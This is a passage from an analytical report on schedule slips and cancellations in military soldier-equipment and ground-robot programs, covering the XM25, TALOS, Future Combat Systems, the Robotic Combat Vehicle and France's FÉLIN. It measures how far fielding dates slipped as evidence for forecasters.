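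The audit also shows that the Army did not know how many XM25s it needed. In July 2013 the general in charge of the Army's infantry and armor school objected that the weapon's lethality was unproven and that a soldier would have to give up his rifle to carry it. That soldier would have only 36 rounds and would be less able to fight at close range. The general wanted to buy fewer, but Army budget officials answered that a smaller order would make each weapon unaffordable.

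The program office then promoted the XM25 to other Army schools, and a 2015 proposal raised the quantity. Budget officials said the larger order was unaffordable too. When auditors asked for the analysis behind the numbers, the school's officials said no formal documentation existed and mentioned work done for the XM29 in the 1980s.

Like Land Warrior, the XM25 spent years in the lowest tier of oversight. It moved up only in February 2015, after auditors found that its cost estimate left out $29 million for the trials in Afghanistan and $22.3 million for development under the XM29. The current costs and quantities are blacked out in the auditors' report. *Army Spills Black Ink All Over XM25 Report* (2016), a Military.com article, notes that the Pentagon regularly publishes such figures for the far more expensive F-35 fighter. The Army had been more open earlier. *XM25 'Punisher' Finds Home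 in Infantry Squads* (2012) gave a price close to $25,000 per weapon. Eleven months later, the program manager hoped to bring the price down to about $35,000, plus $55 a round, once factories replaced hand assembly.

The table below gives the dates the Army expected at different times.

| When | Expectation | Time left | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1999 | XM29 in service by 2007 | 8 years | StrategyPage |
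| September 2000 | XM29 with front-line troops by 2009 | 9 years | StrategyPage |
| November 2009 | XM25 purchases begin in 2012 | 3 years | Lehner |
| December 2010 | XM25 issue begins in 2014 | 4 years | The Register |
| September 2012 | Fielding begins in fall 2014 | 2 years | *XM25 'Punisher' Finds Home in Infantry Squads* |
| August 2013 | First unit takes it into combat in late 2015 | 2 years | Lopez |
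| August 2016 | Decision on full production in mid-2019 | 3 years | Department of Defense Inspector General |

From 2009 on, the XM25 was always expected in two to four years. The promise in the last row is also weaker than the others, because it is for a production decision rather than for issuing weapons to troops.

The inspector general recommended that the Army wait for one more round of government tests in 2016, then either schedule production immediately or cancel. The Army agreed to review the results but would not commit to cancelling if the weapon failed.

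### Twenty missing weapons

A missed delivery ended the XM25 program. Alliant Techsystems, which had become Orbital ATK after a merger, made the ammunition, optics and fire control, and the German gunmaker Heckler & Koch made the weapon (Moss, *Orbital ATK and Heckler & Koch Settle XM25 Lawsuit*, 2018). In early 2017, Orbital ATK sued Heckler & Koch for $27 million for failing to deliver 20 prototypes. It said it had paid Heckler & Koch more than $35 million (*Orbital ATK sues Heckler & Koch over XM25 project*, 2017). Heckler & Koch denied the claim.

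The Army ended Orbital ATK's contract on April 5, 2017, because the company had not delivered the 20 weapons. An Army statement in The War Zone's *The Army's Futuristic 'Punisher' Grenade Launcher Is Officially Dead* says that long negotiations had produced no acceptable alternative. Orbital ATK and Heckler & Koch settled in July 2018, with Heckler & Koch paying $7.5 million (Overt Defense, 2018).

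The Army signed the memorandum terminating the XM25 program on July 24, 2018. It kept 20 of the weapons and the rights to the research, according to Stars and Stripes. The newspaper puts the program's funding at nearly $1 billion and calls the termination the largest item on a list of possible Pentagon savings worth $2.3 billion. Most of the $1 billion had probably not been spent, since the auditors' savings estimate included future purchases and operating costs.

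The Army received none of the 12,500 XM25s it planned to buy. The slip ratio, actual time divided by planned time, can't be calculated for fielding, but the initial production decision gives a minimum. The Army began technology development in May 2008 and planned to make that decision about 42 months later. It still hadn't done so when it ended the contract, 107 months after development began. A forecaster can record the ratio as "more than 2.5, never reached".

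The Army still wanted an airburst weapon, and by November 2023 it had narrowed the contest for a successor, the Precision Grenadier System, to two finalists (Roaten, 2023). If that weapon reaches squads, its fielding date will help show how long an airburst weapon took to develop, but the XM25 will still have missed its projected dates.

### TALOS

SOCOM began the Tactical Assault Light Operator Suit in 2013 at the request of its commander, Admiral William McRaven, who wanted more protection for his troops. A concept video that year raised expectations of armor like that in the *Iron Man* films, according to *Sorry, Marvel Fans*, an article from DSIAC, a Defense Department information center.

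The official promise was narrower. USSOCOM's *Tactical Assault Light Operator Suit*, a 2017 briefing, says a first prototype "will be presented during 2018" and gives no quantity or fielding date. In February 2017 the command's acquisition chief, James Geurts, said the suit was about a year and a half away. He also said that having it do everything the command wanted "was never the intention" (Magnuson 2017).

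The briefing lists the main parts as armor, an exoskeleton, actuation (the motors that move it), power, communications, a base layer and a visual display. The main difficulty is that these parts depend on each other. Armor that covers more of the body soon weighs more than a soldier can carry, so motors must carry it. Motors need batteries, and the added weight requires stronger motors. The suit also has to bend at each joint exactly when the wearer does, because any lag makes it resist his movement. General Electric built the first military exoskeleton in the 1960s. According to The Cove, an Australian Army professional site, no nation appears close to the *Iron Man* version after nearly 60 years.

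In February 2019 a SOCOM spokesman, Lieutenant Phillip Chitty, said the prototype was "not currently suitable for operation in a close combat environment". Task & Purpose's *SOCOM's 'Iron Man' suit may be dead* also quotes him saying there was no intent to field it. SOCOM had wanted the suit for close combat. Another spokesman, Tim Hawkins, gave a second reason, which was that the suit was useful for "kicking down doors" in raids on extremist groups, while the Pentagon now cared more about rivals such as China and Russia. That shift was real, but it doesn't explain why the prototype was unfit for close combat.

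SOCOM had a prototype of the TALOS suit, the Mk 5, by early 2019. A forecast that it would build one by about 2018 would have looked roughly right, but a forecast that commandos would wear one would have failed. SOCOM dropped the suit and moved its effort to a successor, the Hyper-Enabled Operator, which aims to give troops better information instead of armor. The XM25 had a planned quantity, a series of dates and a signed termination. TALOS had a prototype date, but nobody formally promised to field it, so a list of failures can miss a program like this.

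### What survived the suit

SOCOM chose ten subsystems for further work. Three were made of lightweight polyethylene: body armor, an arm-mounted shield and a helmet. The others were leg braces for long marches, a stabilizer for small arms, a virtual-reality planning tool, a heads-up display, better night-vision tubes, a weapon sight and a system for managing power.

According to Hawkins, the new armor protected 44 percent of the body against small-arms fire, compared with 19 percent for standard infantry armor, and weighed about three pounds less. It meets McRaven's original request fairly directly and needs no motors. The armor is good evidence that the research wasn't wasted.

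The ten parts are poor evidence that TALOS was delivered. TALOS was meant to be a single suit that combined protection, strength and information, but the prototype never had the suit-wide connections this required. Only the leg braces remained of the exoskeleton. When Hawkins spoke, SOCOM was still testing the parts and "looking to incorporate" them into regular programs, so they were only candidates for fielding.

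It is also hard to know how much credit TALOS deserves for later improvements in equipment. Special operations troops were already using helmets, sights and night-vision goggles, and SOCOM would presumably have improved them without a powered suit. TALOS's former chief engineer said that its display work had "paved the way" for the documents behind the Army's IVAS headset, but almost any research program could claim success on such loose grounds.

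A forecaster should count zero for the TALOS suit and forecast each part separately, with its own start date and quantity. If troops later receive the armor, that counts as a success for the armor, and the suit's count stays at zero.

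## The Future Combat Systems robots and the one-third unmanned goal

The Army set its own schedules for Land Warrior and the XM25, but the U.S. Congress set the schedule for military robots. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2001 made it "a goal of the Armed Forces" to field enough "unmanned, remotely controlled technology" that one-third of operational deep-strike aircraft would be unmanned by 2010 and one-third of operational ground combat vehicles by 2015. The military missed both goals. The Army had counted on Future Combat Systems (FCS), a huge modernization program, to meet the ground goal, but FCS ended early, as did the Army's later attempts to build a robot combat vehicle.

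### What the goals covered

The idea came from the Senate Armed Services Committee (2000), which added $246.3 million to its version of the bill to speed up the technology. Its chairman, John Warner, presented the effort as a lesson of the 1999 air war over Kosovo. In the final act, Congress reserved $100 million for demonstrations with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and asked for a progress report by the end of January 2001. The act set no penalty for missing the deadlines.

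The goals were narrower than they sound. Remotely controlled machines counted as unmanned, so neither goal required a vehicle that could drive itself. One-way attack drones did not count, because the military had to be able to recover and reuse a machine. "Ground combat vehicles" meant only those the Army acquired through FCS, so the thousands of tanks it already owned did not affect the fraction.

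Later accounts overstated the goal. Nextgov's *Common ground for unmanned vehicles* (2003) described a mandate covering one in three future Army systems. A commentary from CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, put the goal at 30 percent of all Army vehicles. Congress set neither goal, so a forecaster who used either version would be scoring the wrong target.

For the aircraft goal, Congress envisioned a fleet of B-2 bombers, F-117 attack jets and at least 30 new unmanned aircraft able to get through working air defenses. The new aircraft never joined the fleet. *UAVs (Follow Up)* (2007), a Military.com article, still described the Navy's candidate, the X-47B, as a demonstrator and emphasized the risk of landing a 20,000-pound jet on an aircraft carrier with nobody aboard. The Pentagon bought many drones after 2001, but according to *Thinking About the U.S. Military's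 Next Generation UAS Force* (2013), it concentrated on fairly cheap surveillance aircraft for wars in which the enemy had little air defense. The Air Force retired the F-117 in 2008, leaving about 20 B-2s. Ten unmanned bombers would then have made up a third of the fleet, but the Air Force had publicly fielded none.

Army officials were at first more confident about the ground goal than Congress was. In early 2003 A. Michael Andrews II, the Army's research chief, told Nextgov that the first batch of FCS vehicles would take the Army past one-third by the end of the decade. As the 2015 deadline approached, the Army's acquisition chief, Heidi Shyu, admitted that the Army would fall well short. She called the target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says*. She said ground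 robots had been useful for particular jobs such as neutralizing roadside bombs. By then the Pentagon had cancelled FCS, so no vehicles were left that fit Congress's definition of the goal.

### The robots in the plan

The Army started FCS in May 2003 to replace its heavy brigades, which took too long to deploy, with lighter ones. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) describes the central idea as replacing mass with information. Soldiers on a shared network would see and hit the enemy first, so their vehicles could carry less armor.

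Boeing and a partner company managed the program for the Army as "lead system integrator", helping to write the requirements and choose the subcontractors. The Army told auditors it lacked the resources to field anything so complex by its usual methods on the timetable its chief of staff had set, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007).

By 2008 the Army had cut the plan from 18 systems to 14. It still wanted eight types of crewed vehicle, along with drones, sensors, a missile launcher and four ground robots:

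- an armed robot for assaults;
- a robot to find and clear mines;
- a robot to carry equipment for soldiers on foot;
- a small robot that a soldier could carry and send ahead into a building.

Four of the twelve ground vehicle types in Future Combat Systems were robots, which is exactly a third. But Congress wanted a third of combat vehicles, rather than of vehicle types, to be unmanned, and a robot light enough to carry is hardly a combat vehicle. Even the complete program might therefore have missed the goal.

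The Autonomous Navigation System (ANS), a kit of sensors, processors and software from General Dynamics Robotic Systems, was supposed to drive the larger robots. The Army planned to put it on as many as 13 types of vehicle, some of them crewed. According to GAO's *Cancellation of the Army's Autonomous Navigation System* (2012), an operator could steer the vehicle remotely or let it follow a road, another vehicle or a walking soldier on its own.

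### Technology, software and cost

GAO's main objection was that the Army had started FCS before the technology was ready. Every key technology should have been mature in 2003. In 2007 the Army rated about 80 percent of them mature, twice the share of the year before, but it used a lower standard than GAO's and, unlike the year before, did the rating itself. In 2008, with FCS already halfway through its development schedule, GAO found that the program's 44 critical technologies were only approaching the maturity needed to start a program.

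By 2007 the estimated amount of software for FCS had doubled, to more than any other weapon program had needed. A year later the Army raised the estimate again, from 63 million lines of code to 95 million, roughly three times the original figure. FCS also relied on two radio and network programs that it did not control, and the Pentagon had restructured both several times. Delays in those programs mattered for the robots too, because a robot without a radio link can't receive commands or send back sensor data.

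The Army's cost estimate for FCS barely changed between 2007 and 2008, from $160.7 billion to $160.9 billion, but the 2008 program had four fewer systems. Independent estimates in 2007 ran from $203 billion to nearly $234 billion. The Army rejected them and said it would cut more from the program if it had to.

GAO also criticized the order of events. The Army planned its preliminary design review for February 2009, almost six years into the program, and its decision on initial production for 2013. By then Congress would have provided about $39 billion, but the Army would not have tested prototypes built to the production design. Congress added to the haste by ordering the Army to produce and field one of the vehicles, a cannon, early. GAO warned that troops could not use the first cannons without significant modifications.

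In 2003 Andrews expected the robots before 2010, but in 2008 the Army did not plan to even decide on production until 2013. That would have left about two years to build enough robots to meet Congress's 2015 deadline.

### The 2009 cancellation

Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced in April 2009 that he would cancel the crewed vehicles, and the Pentagon formally ended FCS that June. Gates objected that the designers had relied on information in place of armor, when roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan were destroying lightly protected vehicles whose crews never saw the enemy. The Army had spent about $8 billion on FCS by March 2007, and most accounts put the final total at around $18 billion. It never fielded any of the eight crewed vehicles, but it kept developing a few other parts of the program for its infantry brigades, including the small carried robot.

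The Army asked the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to explain what had gone wrong. *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program*, a 2012 report by Christopher Pernin and colleagues, traced much of the trouble to the original concept, which the Army adopted before checking whether engineers could build the vehicles. The Army wanted a vehicle light enough to fly in a C-130 transport aircraft but able to protect its crew about as well as a far heavier tank. It also fixed detailed requirements too early, depended on immature technology and outside programs, and had too few engineers of its own to check the integrator's work.

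RAND and GAO largely agree, although GAO puts more weight on immature technology and RAND on how the Army chose what to build. Neither attributes the cancellation to the robots. Gates's complaint was about armor for people, which robots don't need, and the robots were cancelled along with the program that funded them.

### The navigation system on its own

ANS continued for about two years after FCS ended. The Army planned to put it on a new robot, the Multi-Mission Unmanned Ground Vehicle, which could carry weapons, sensors or equipment for dealing with roadside bombs. The Army cancelled both ANS and the robot in 2011.

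Much of ANS worked. The Army and General Dynamics told GAO that about 90 percent of the hardware and 75 percent of the software was complete. The company had installed it on nine different vehicles, though never on an FCS vehicle, because none was available. The test vehicles avoided obstacles and followed a leader or a set route over varied terrain at moderate speed.

These percentages make ANS look closer to completion than it was. The company had planned the software in three phases of increasing autonomy. It had finished the first phase and most of the second, and had only begun the third. The remaining work included two of the system's hardest tasks, driving at the higher speeds the Army required and following a soldier on foot without hurting him. The Army cancelled ANS before independent testers had tried it.

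Before the Army decided whether to keep funding ANS, it had a Red Team of robotics experts review the system. The team spent ten days in 2011 comparing ANS with six other systems, among them Google's driverless car and two Marine Corps cargo robots. It concluded that ANS offered nothing unique in basic navigation. The Army also had no requirement for the system, so the team saw no justification for continuing it.

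The comparison was rather thin, since the Red Team ran no field trials and used no test data, relying on its members' existing knowledge and observations. Some members worked at the Army's tank research center, which sponsored one of the six rival systems, though GAO did not accuse them of bias. The team credited ANS with more demonstrations than its rivals and with equipment hardened against shock and electromagnetic interference. ANS could also drive off-road, while the commercial systems had operated almost entirely on pavement.

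Price was probably not decisive. The Army expected to pay about $250,000 for each ANS kit, compared with more than $300,000 for each of the Marine Corps systems and $150,000 for Google's. Hardening the kit for combat was the largest cost. Some of the expense came from FCS requirements that the Army had told General Dynamics to keep working to after FCS ended, such as having enough sensors to drive as fast backward as forward.

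The Army stopped mainly because it never got an approved requirement for the new robot. This was partly because users kept changing their priorities. The Army began drafting a preliminary document on unmanned systems in November 2009 and was still revising it in August 2012. Commanders in the field sent urgent requests for robots to counter roadside bombs, but the Pentagon ranked those requests below other needs, in part because the bomb-detecting sensors were not ready.

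General Dynamics offered to finish its work for $35 million in fiscal 2012, but the Army declined. Cancelling the robot and its navigation system, ANS, freed about $2.5 billion that the Army had planned to spend from fiscal 2013 to 2017. The Army kept the finished hardware and the right to use some of the software and technical data for government purposes. GAO found several smaller robot projects still running, but most were far less developed than ANS had been.

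### The Robotic Combat Vehicle

The next attempt was the Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV), a robot that would scout ahead of crewed armored vehicles and guard their flanks. A January 2019 Army plan described three versions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025). The lightest would weigh up to 10 tons, and the Army was prepared to lose it in combat. The heaviest would weigh up to 30 tons and carry a gun able to defeat any known armored vehicle. Soldiers in nearby crewed vehicles would control the robots, and the Army hoped better software would eventually let one soldier control several.

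In January 2020 the Army ordered four light prototypes from QinetiQ and four medium ones from Textron. By August 2023 it had put off the medium version to concentrate on the light one, and in March 2024 it described a single vehicle with a common chassis.

In September 2023, the Army picked four companies to build new prototypes and gave a fielding date. The U.S. Army's *Army selects four companies for Robotic Combat Vehicle prototypes* lists a schedule of one winner in fiscal 2025, up to nine complete prototypes in 2026, a production decision in 2027 and the first unit equipped in 2028.

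The driving software was behind, and officials conceded that early robots could do only limited missions with the Army's own package, the Robotic Technology Kernel. Defense Daily's *Army, DIU Tap Eight Firms To Work On Autonomy Software* reported that the Army also brought in eight companies, including Anduril and Palantir, to work on the software. After a test in June 2024, an Army official said that industry was "nowhere near where people think in terms of off-road autonomy". Driving cross-country is harder than driving on a road, which is mostly flat and has edges, because the software has to determine whether tall grass hides a ditch and whether a bush will bend or stop the vehicle.

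The competition still kept to its schedule of choosing a winner around March 2025, and early that month industry sources learned that Textron's Ripsaw 3 had won. The Army never signed the contract. Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition* reports that leaders had marked the program for cuts in an exercise to move 8 percent of the budget to higher priorities. On May 1, Major General Glenn Dean, who oversaw the Army's ground combat programs, wrote to his staff that development would stop. One Army official said the service did not want to choose a single company and "pay almost $3 million per copy".

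Senator Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, called the cancellation "terribly unfair and a real mistake", according to Defense Daily's *Collins Slams Army's Decision To Cancel Robotic Combat Vehicle*. The Textron business that created the Ripsaw is in her home state of Maine. The Congressional Research Service thought the Army was changing direction and had not given up on robot vehicles. Both views may be right, but the vehicle due in 2028 will not be delivered, so its delivered fraction will be zero.

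When the Army stopped work on the RCV, the first unit was still officially due in fiscal 2028, a date that had never slipped, and the selection had happened on time. A forecaster watching only for delays would have had no warning, although the shrinking number of versions and the June 2024 software test were both bad signs.

In August 2025 the Army asked companies about a cheaper robot, the Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicle. Breaking Defense's *Army moving out with cheaper Robotic Combat Vehicle competition* (2025) gives a price limit of $650,000, less than a quarter of what the RCV would have cost. The robot should carry more than 2,200 pounds, reach 25 miles per hour off-road and travel at least 140 miles. Soldiers should be able to steer it remotely, send it along waypoints, have it follow a leader or leave it on guard. By 2011 ANS could already follow routes and leaders, though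 more slowly than the Army then required, so for these abilities the Army was asking for little more than it had abandoned 14 years earlier. The Army has apparently not announced a winner or a fielding date since.

Smaller projects have moved faster. In August 2025 the Army gave three companies a total of about $15.5 million to put commercial driving software on its existing infantry trucks (John, 2025, *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*). Soldiers were to evaluate the trucks in May 2026. The Army has also chosen companies to build robots that carry supplies forward and wounded soldiers back. In July 2026 it picked vendors for robots that breach obstacles, and a unit will assess the robots in early 2027 before the Army decides on production (Breaking Defense, 2026).

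The Marine Corps is further along. In June 2026 it signed its first production contract for autonomous ground vehicles, for use in air defense (Williams, 2026, *Marine Corps inks first contract for autonomous ground vehicle production*). The contract is worth nearly $20 million, which would buy about 30 vehicles at the Army's price limit. This is a step toward fielding, but far short of making a third of a vehicle fleet unmanned.

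### Software, hardware, requirements or budgets

The Army's own requirements did the most to stop FCS. The Army had asked for vehicles that were both light and well protected, and the hardware could not meet both demands. Perfect driving software would not have changed Gates's decision to cancel the program. Cost also mattered, since independent estimates were far above what the Army planned to spend, but the Pentagon had tolerated that gap for several years.

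ANS also stopped mainly for lack of a requirement. Finishing the work in progress would have cost $35 million, and the Army had set aside $2.5 billion for the robot and its navigation system, so it could have afforded to continue if it had wanted the robot. Better software might still have helped, because the Red Team judged each system only on what it had already demonstrated. A vehicle that could safely follow a soldier at full speed would have been harder to dismiss as nothing special.

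The RCV is a less clear case. Price and the budget exercise ended it. The vehicle itself seems to have been the Army's smallest problem, since four companies were competing to build it and Textron's was good enough to win. But the software probably made the price harder to defend, because a $3 million robot that needs a soldier's constant attention from another vehicle is a poor bargain. It would look much better if one soldier could run four of them. The official who complained about the price also said that the Army wanted to bring in "the best software folk".

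These cases leave open whether autonomy software was the real obstacle, because the Pentagon or the Army ended all three efforts before independent testers could find out whether the robots could drive themselves in realistic conditions. The Army's own June 2024 test suggests that the software might well have failed such testing. Commercial driving software has improved since then, which makes a technical failure less likely in the current projects but does much less to reduce the risk that the Army will change its mind about what the robots are for or decide to spend the money on something else.

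## France's FÉLIN soldier system

All the programs described so far were American, so their delays might come from the way the Pentagon buys equipment. The French program helps test that explanation. In 2004 France ordered FÉLIN, which had much the same purpose as Land Warrior, through its own procurement agency and under its own parliament. French infantry received FÉLIN in large numbers, but the first regiment got it three years late, and soldiers found parts of it too heavy to use as the designers intended.

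FÉLIN's name comes from the French for "infantryman with integrated equipment and communications". Sagem, a French electronics company now part of Safran, built the system.

### What a FÉLIN soldier carried

Altair, a Polish defense magazine, calls FÉLIN the French answer to Land Warrior. Both systems combined a computer, a radio, a GPS receiver, a small helmet display, electronic rifle sights, and new clothing and body armor. Both let soldiers send their commander images from their rifle sights, and let commanders track their troops on a screen.

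The French design differed from Land Warrior in ways that probably helped it. Squad and section leaders had a special terminal for orders and data, so the system did not depend on every rifleman reading a map in an eyepiece. The US Army reached a similar arrangement with Nett Warrior, but only after Land Warrior had failed. A headband picked up soldiers' speech as vibrations in the skull, which let them speak quietly. Army Recognition also describes a kit for France's infantry vehicles that kept the vehicle's command system synchronized with the section leader's terminal and recharged batteries, which had been a large part of Land Warrior's expected running costs.

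### The schedule

Troops tried early versions of FÉLIN for two years from 1999, and in 2001 the Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), the French procurement agency, paid competing companies for design studies. According to Army Technology, a trade site, the DGA fixed the cost and delivery dates but left the technical specifications open. This should have protected the schedule, because a contractor that ran into difficulty could drop features to save time.

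The DGA signed the contract with Sagem on March 1, 2004. That May, Christian Estrosi, a member of the National Assembly, asked in *Question écrite n° 39892* (2004) when the whole infantry would have the system. The defense ministry replied in July that the first units would get it from September 2007, two-thirds of infantry regiments by the end of 2008 and all of them by September 2010. A year later, the ministry gave the same final date in its reply to Bourg-Broc's *Question écrite n° 63211*, and added that the infantry needed 22,588 sets and that two-thirds of the regiments meant twelve regiments. In both replies, the ministry said it would pay particular attention to keeping these dates.

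FÉLIN missed all of its earlier deadlines. By the time the contractor was ready for production, Army Technology was reporting a new schedule, under which the first regiment would be equipped in the second quarter of 2010 and the last in 2015. The 1st Infantry Regiment, at Sarrebourg in eastern France, was the first to get the system. Sagem delivered the regiment's sets by the end of August 2010, and the regiment planned to issue them to soldiers between October and mid-November, according to DefenceTalk, a military news site.

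| Milestone | First plan | Actual | Months from contract, planned and actual | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First regiment equipped | September 2007 | November 2010 | 42 and 80 | 1.9 |
| Twelve regiments equipped | End of 2008 | By autumn 2013 | 58 and about 115 | About 2.0 |
| All infantry equipped | September 2010 | After June 2014 | 78 and more than 123 | More than 1.5 |

The date for the twelfth regiment comes from the army chief's testimony to the National Assembly on the 2014 budget. The regiment may have received its equipment some weeks or months earlier, which would lower the ratio slightly.

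The ministry didn't explain the delay in its replies, but the dates show that most of it arose in development and testing, before the system qualified. In 2005 the ministry expected to settle the design of the first complete prototypes by the end of March 2006, evaluate them in the second half of that year and equip a regiment by September 2007. That left about nine months to correct faults, approve the design and build a thousand sets. The system didn't pass its official qualification until April 30, 2010, and Sagem delivered the first regiment's sets about four months later. Land Warrior's first schedule also allowed too little time for development and testing.

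A forecaster who relied on FÉLIN's revised schedule would have been much more accurate than one who relied on Land Warrior's. The first regiment was only a few months behind the revised date. Sagem had nearly finished development when the schedule was revised, so that date depended mostly on factory output.

### How many sets, and at what price

*Défense : équipement des forces*, a Senate budget report by Pintat and Reiner (2011), puts the program at about €1 billion and the average set at about €36,000 in 2011 prices. That average is 38 percent above an early estimate of €26,000, but part of the difference probably comes from comparing different sets. Altair gives €26,000 as the price of the basic set for a private soldier, while the senators' figure is an average that includes the more elaborate sets for leaders. Inflation accounts for some of the rest.

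By November 2011 the government had ordered all 22,588 sets and received 3,838. Deliveries then sped up, and the DGA had accepted 10,170 by the end of November 2012, according to Altair's *FELIN na półmetku* (2012). That was 45 percent of the order, two years after the whole infantry was due to have the system.

In September 2010, the delivered fraction was zero. The first regiment's sets had left the factory but had not yet reached its soldiers. Counting those sets would raise the fraction to only about 4 percent.

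The program's outcome is harder to assess. The army chief told parliament that the equipment plan had shrunk and would finish in 2014. In June 2014 the ministry said that four infantry regiments still had no FÉLIN. The senators had equated four regiments with 4,036 sets, so the army can have issued at most about 18,500 of the 22,588 sets originally planned, or 82 percent. A French infantry magazine posted by IRSEM (2025), the defense ministry's strategic research institute, reports that the FÉLIN target "has been reached". The issue is much older than the posting, since it describes the Griffon armored vehicle, in service since 2019, as still to come. It doesn't specify whether the target was the original number or the smaller one.

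According to Army Technology, the first plan also included 9,000 more sets for armored, engineer and artillery regiments, which the ministry intended to equip after the infantry. In 2011 the senators gave the whole target as 22,588 sets, which did not include these 9,000. A forecaster who counted them as promised would have to divide by about 31,500 instead.

### Afghanistan

FÉLIN was used in combat soon after troops received it. From December 2011 to May 2012, nearly 800 soldiers of Battle Group Picardie, most of them from the 1st Infantry Regiment, used it in the Surobi district, east of Kabul. The deployment began seven years and nine months after the contract. Land Warrior took more than eleven years from the start of development to reach combat, with about half as many sets.

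After four months, some users wrote an internal summary of what they had learned. Mars Attaque (2012), a French defense blog, describes it in detail. Users liked the location system, which let commanders hold a larger area because they knew where their people were. With the new infrared sight, they could hit targets at up to 500 meters, compared with an earlier average of 400.

Soldiers disliked the weight of the rifle sight and the batteries. In the mountain winter, the batteries ran down before the 72 hours a section was supposed to manage without resupply, so soldiers had to recharge them more often. The cables also twisted. Soldiers carried the sight in a backpack while they moved into position and fitted it only for guard duty or for watching over others. They could use a lighter commercial sight instead.

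So a soldier on the move carried the weight of FÉLIN's most useful part but could not aim with it. The blog describes this as intelligent adaptation and praises the system for being modular enough to allow it. That is a fair view of what the soldiers did, but it reflects less well on the plan, since the army had bought a set meant to work as a whole. The blog gives no figure for how much equipment stayed at base, and its coverage is enthusiastic, announcing "a new era" for French regiments.

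Users at home had similar complaints. The 8th Marine Infantry Parachute Regiment tried FÉLIN at the army's urban combat center, and *Le Félin*, on the French military site Theatrum Belli, describes the system as effective but in need of work on its fragility, weight and battery life. The site's editor added a note regretting the lack of feedback from operations abroad. The trade magazine Soldier Modernisation gives the most favorable account, calling the French infantryman "inseparable from FELIN". It reports that the 2nd Marine Infantry Regiment received the system in September 2012, took it to Mali the following January and was in the Central African Republic a year later. This is good evidence that ordinary regiments deployed with FÉLIN, but it doesn't show which parts their soldiers wore on patrol.

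The ministry had also decided in 2005 that regiments would keep the equipment in special storerooms, rather than leave it with soldiers, because it was sensitive. A regiment could therefore count as equipped while its sets were in storage between exercises.

### Taking weight off

The best evidence about FÉLIN's weight comes from the ministry. In March 2014, answering Cornut-Gentille's *Question écrite n° 47842*, it said that FÉLIN had added 4 to 5 kilograms to a load of about 40 kilograms, and that the first user feedback had shown a need for lighter and more modular equipment. Cornut-Gentille then asked for a breakdown, and the reply to his *Question écrite n° 53587* gives the load of an ordinary soldier equipped for 24 hours, including clothes and weapon. V1.3 is the lighter version the ministry was planning.

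| Part of the load | Before FÉLIN | With FÉLIN | Planned V1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon, ammunition and sights | 11 kg | 14 kg | 14 kg |
| Radio, GPS and batteries | 3 kg | 3 kg | 3 kg |
| Helmet and body armor | 11 kg | 14 kg | 14 kg |
| Clothing, harness and pack | 15 kg | 14 kg | 9 kg |
| Total | 40 kg | 45 kg | 40 kg |

The extra weight in the table came from the sights and the armor. Surprisingly, the electronics that made FÉLIN a digital system added nothing to the total. The complaint about batteries may therefore have been more about how often soldiers had to charge them and carry spares than about the weight of the radio set. The ministry said that British soldiers carried 45 kilograms and Americans up to 70, but it did not show that those figures covered the same items.

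FÉLIN was also bulky. Soldiers felt squeezed by the layers, overheated in hot countries and had trouble raising the rifle to aim, partly because they wore one vest for electronics and another for armor. V1.3 would merge the two vests into one, which accounts for the 5 kilograms saved. It would also let soldiers use the weapon and sight without the radio set, which implies that the first version tied them to the radio and so was less modular than the Afghan feedback suggests.

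V1.3 was late too. The ministry had promised it for 2015, starting with the four regiments that had no FÉLIN. The DGA did not announce the contract with Sagem until April 2015, according to Deagel's *Sagem to Upgrade French Army's Felin Soldier Gear to V1.3 Standard* (2015). The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 36* (2016) records the general in charge of the army's technical section telling deputies in February 2016 that he would propose a FÉLIN up to six kilograms lighter for adoption that summer, and that troops could deploy with it before the end of the year.

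At the same hearing, the general described a much faster project. During the November 2015 attacks in Paris, callers overloaded the telephone network around the Stade de France. The army responded with Auxylium, a system of smartphones on a private military network, and planned to have about a thousand in use by June 2016. Auxylium did far less than FÉLIN, but its users were soldiers patrolling French cities, who did not need infrared sights or a link to an armored vehicle. They mainly needed to talk and share data, which phones could do.

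The army replaced much of the rest piece by piece. In 2016 it chose a German rifle to succeed the FAMAS, the French rifle on which FÉLIN's sights were mounted. A later program, described in the Ministère des Armées' *Combattant 2020*, brought a new uniform, vest and helmet from several suppliers, whereas FÉLIN had bundled these items into one contract.

### Britain and Germany

Britain's equivalent, Future Integrated Soldier Technology (FIST), began a year before the FÉLIN contract, when the Ministry of Defence chose Thales in March 2003. FIST was meant to be a modular set connecting a soldier's weapon, sights and other equipment, with communications from Bowman, the army's separate radio program. The ministry ended up buying mostly sights and other target-finding devices. Troops got useful equipment, but Britain never issued a connected set to its whole infantry. A slip ratio based on the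 first FIST plan and the delivery date of the sights would therefore be meaningless.

Germany bought its Infanterist der Zukunft (IdZ, "infantryman of the future") system in small batches. The army used a basic version on operations in the 2000s, and in 2012 and 2013 ordered an expanded version from Rheinmetall for about 900 soldiers, some of whom took it to Afghanistan. A much larger order came only in 2025. A forecast that German troops would have a networked soldier system by 2013 would have been right, but a forecast that most of the infantry would have one by then would have been wrong by more than a decade.

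### Late, and only partly used

FÉLIN took almost twice the promised time to reach its first regiment, a slip ratio of 1.9, compared with 2.4 for Land Warrior's first combat use. France had no Pentagon budget process, but the companies had to make the same kinds of parts work together on a soldier's body, so such delays are not unique to American procurement. One foreign program can't show how large the usual delay is outside the United States.

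The bigger difference is that France finished its program. One reason may be that it knew what it wanted to buy. The ministry's 2005 target of 22,588 sets was unchanged in 2011, whereas the US Army took years to settle on a quantity for Land Warrior and never settled on one for the XM25. Sagem was also the contractor throughout, while Land Warrior changed builders and designs.

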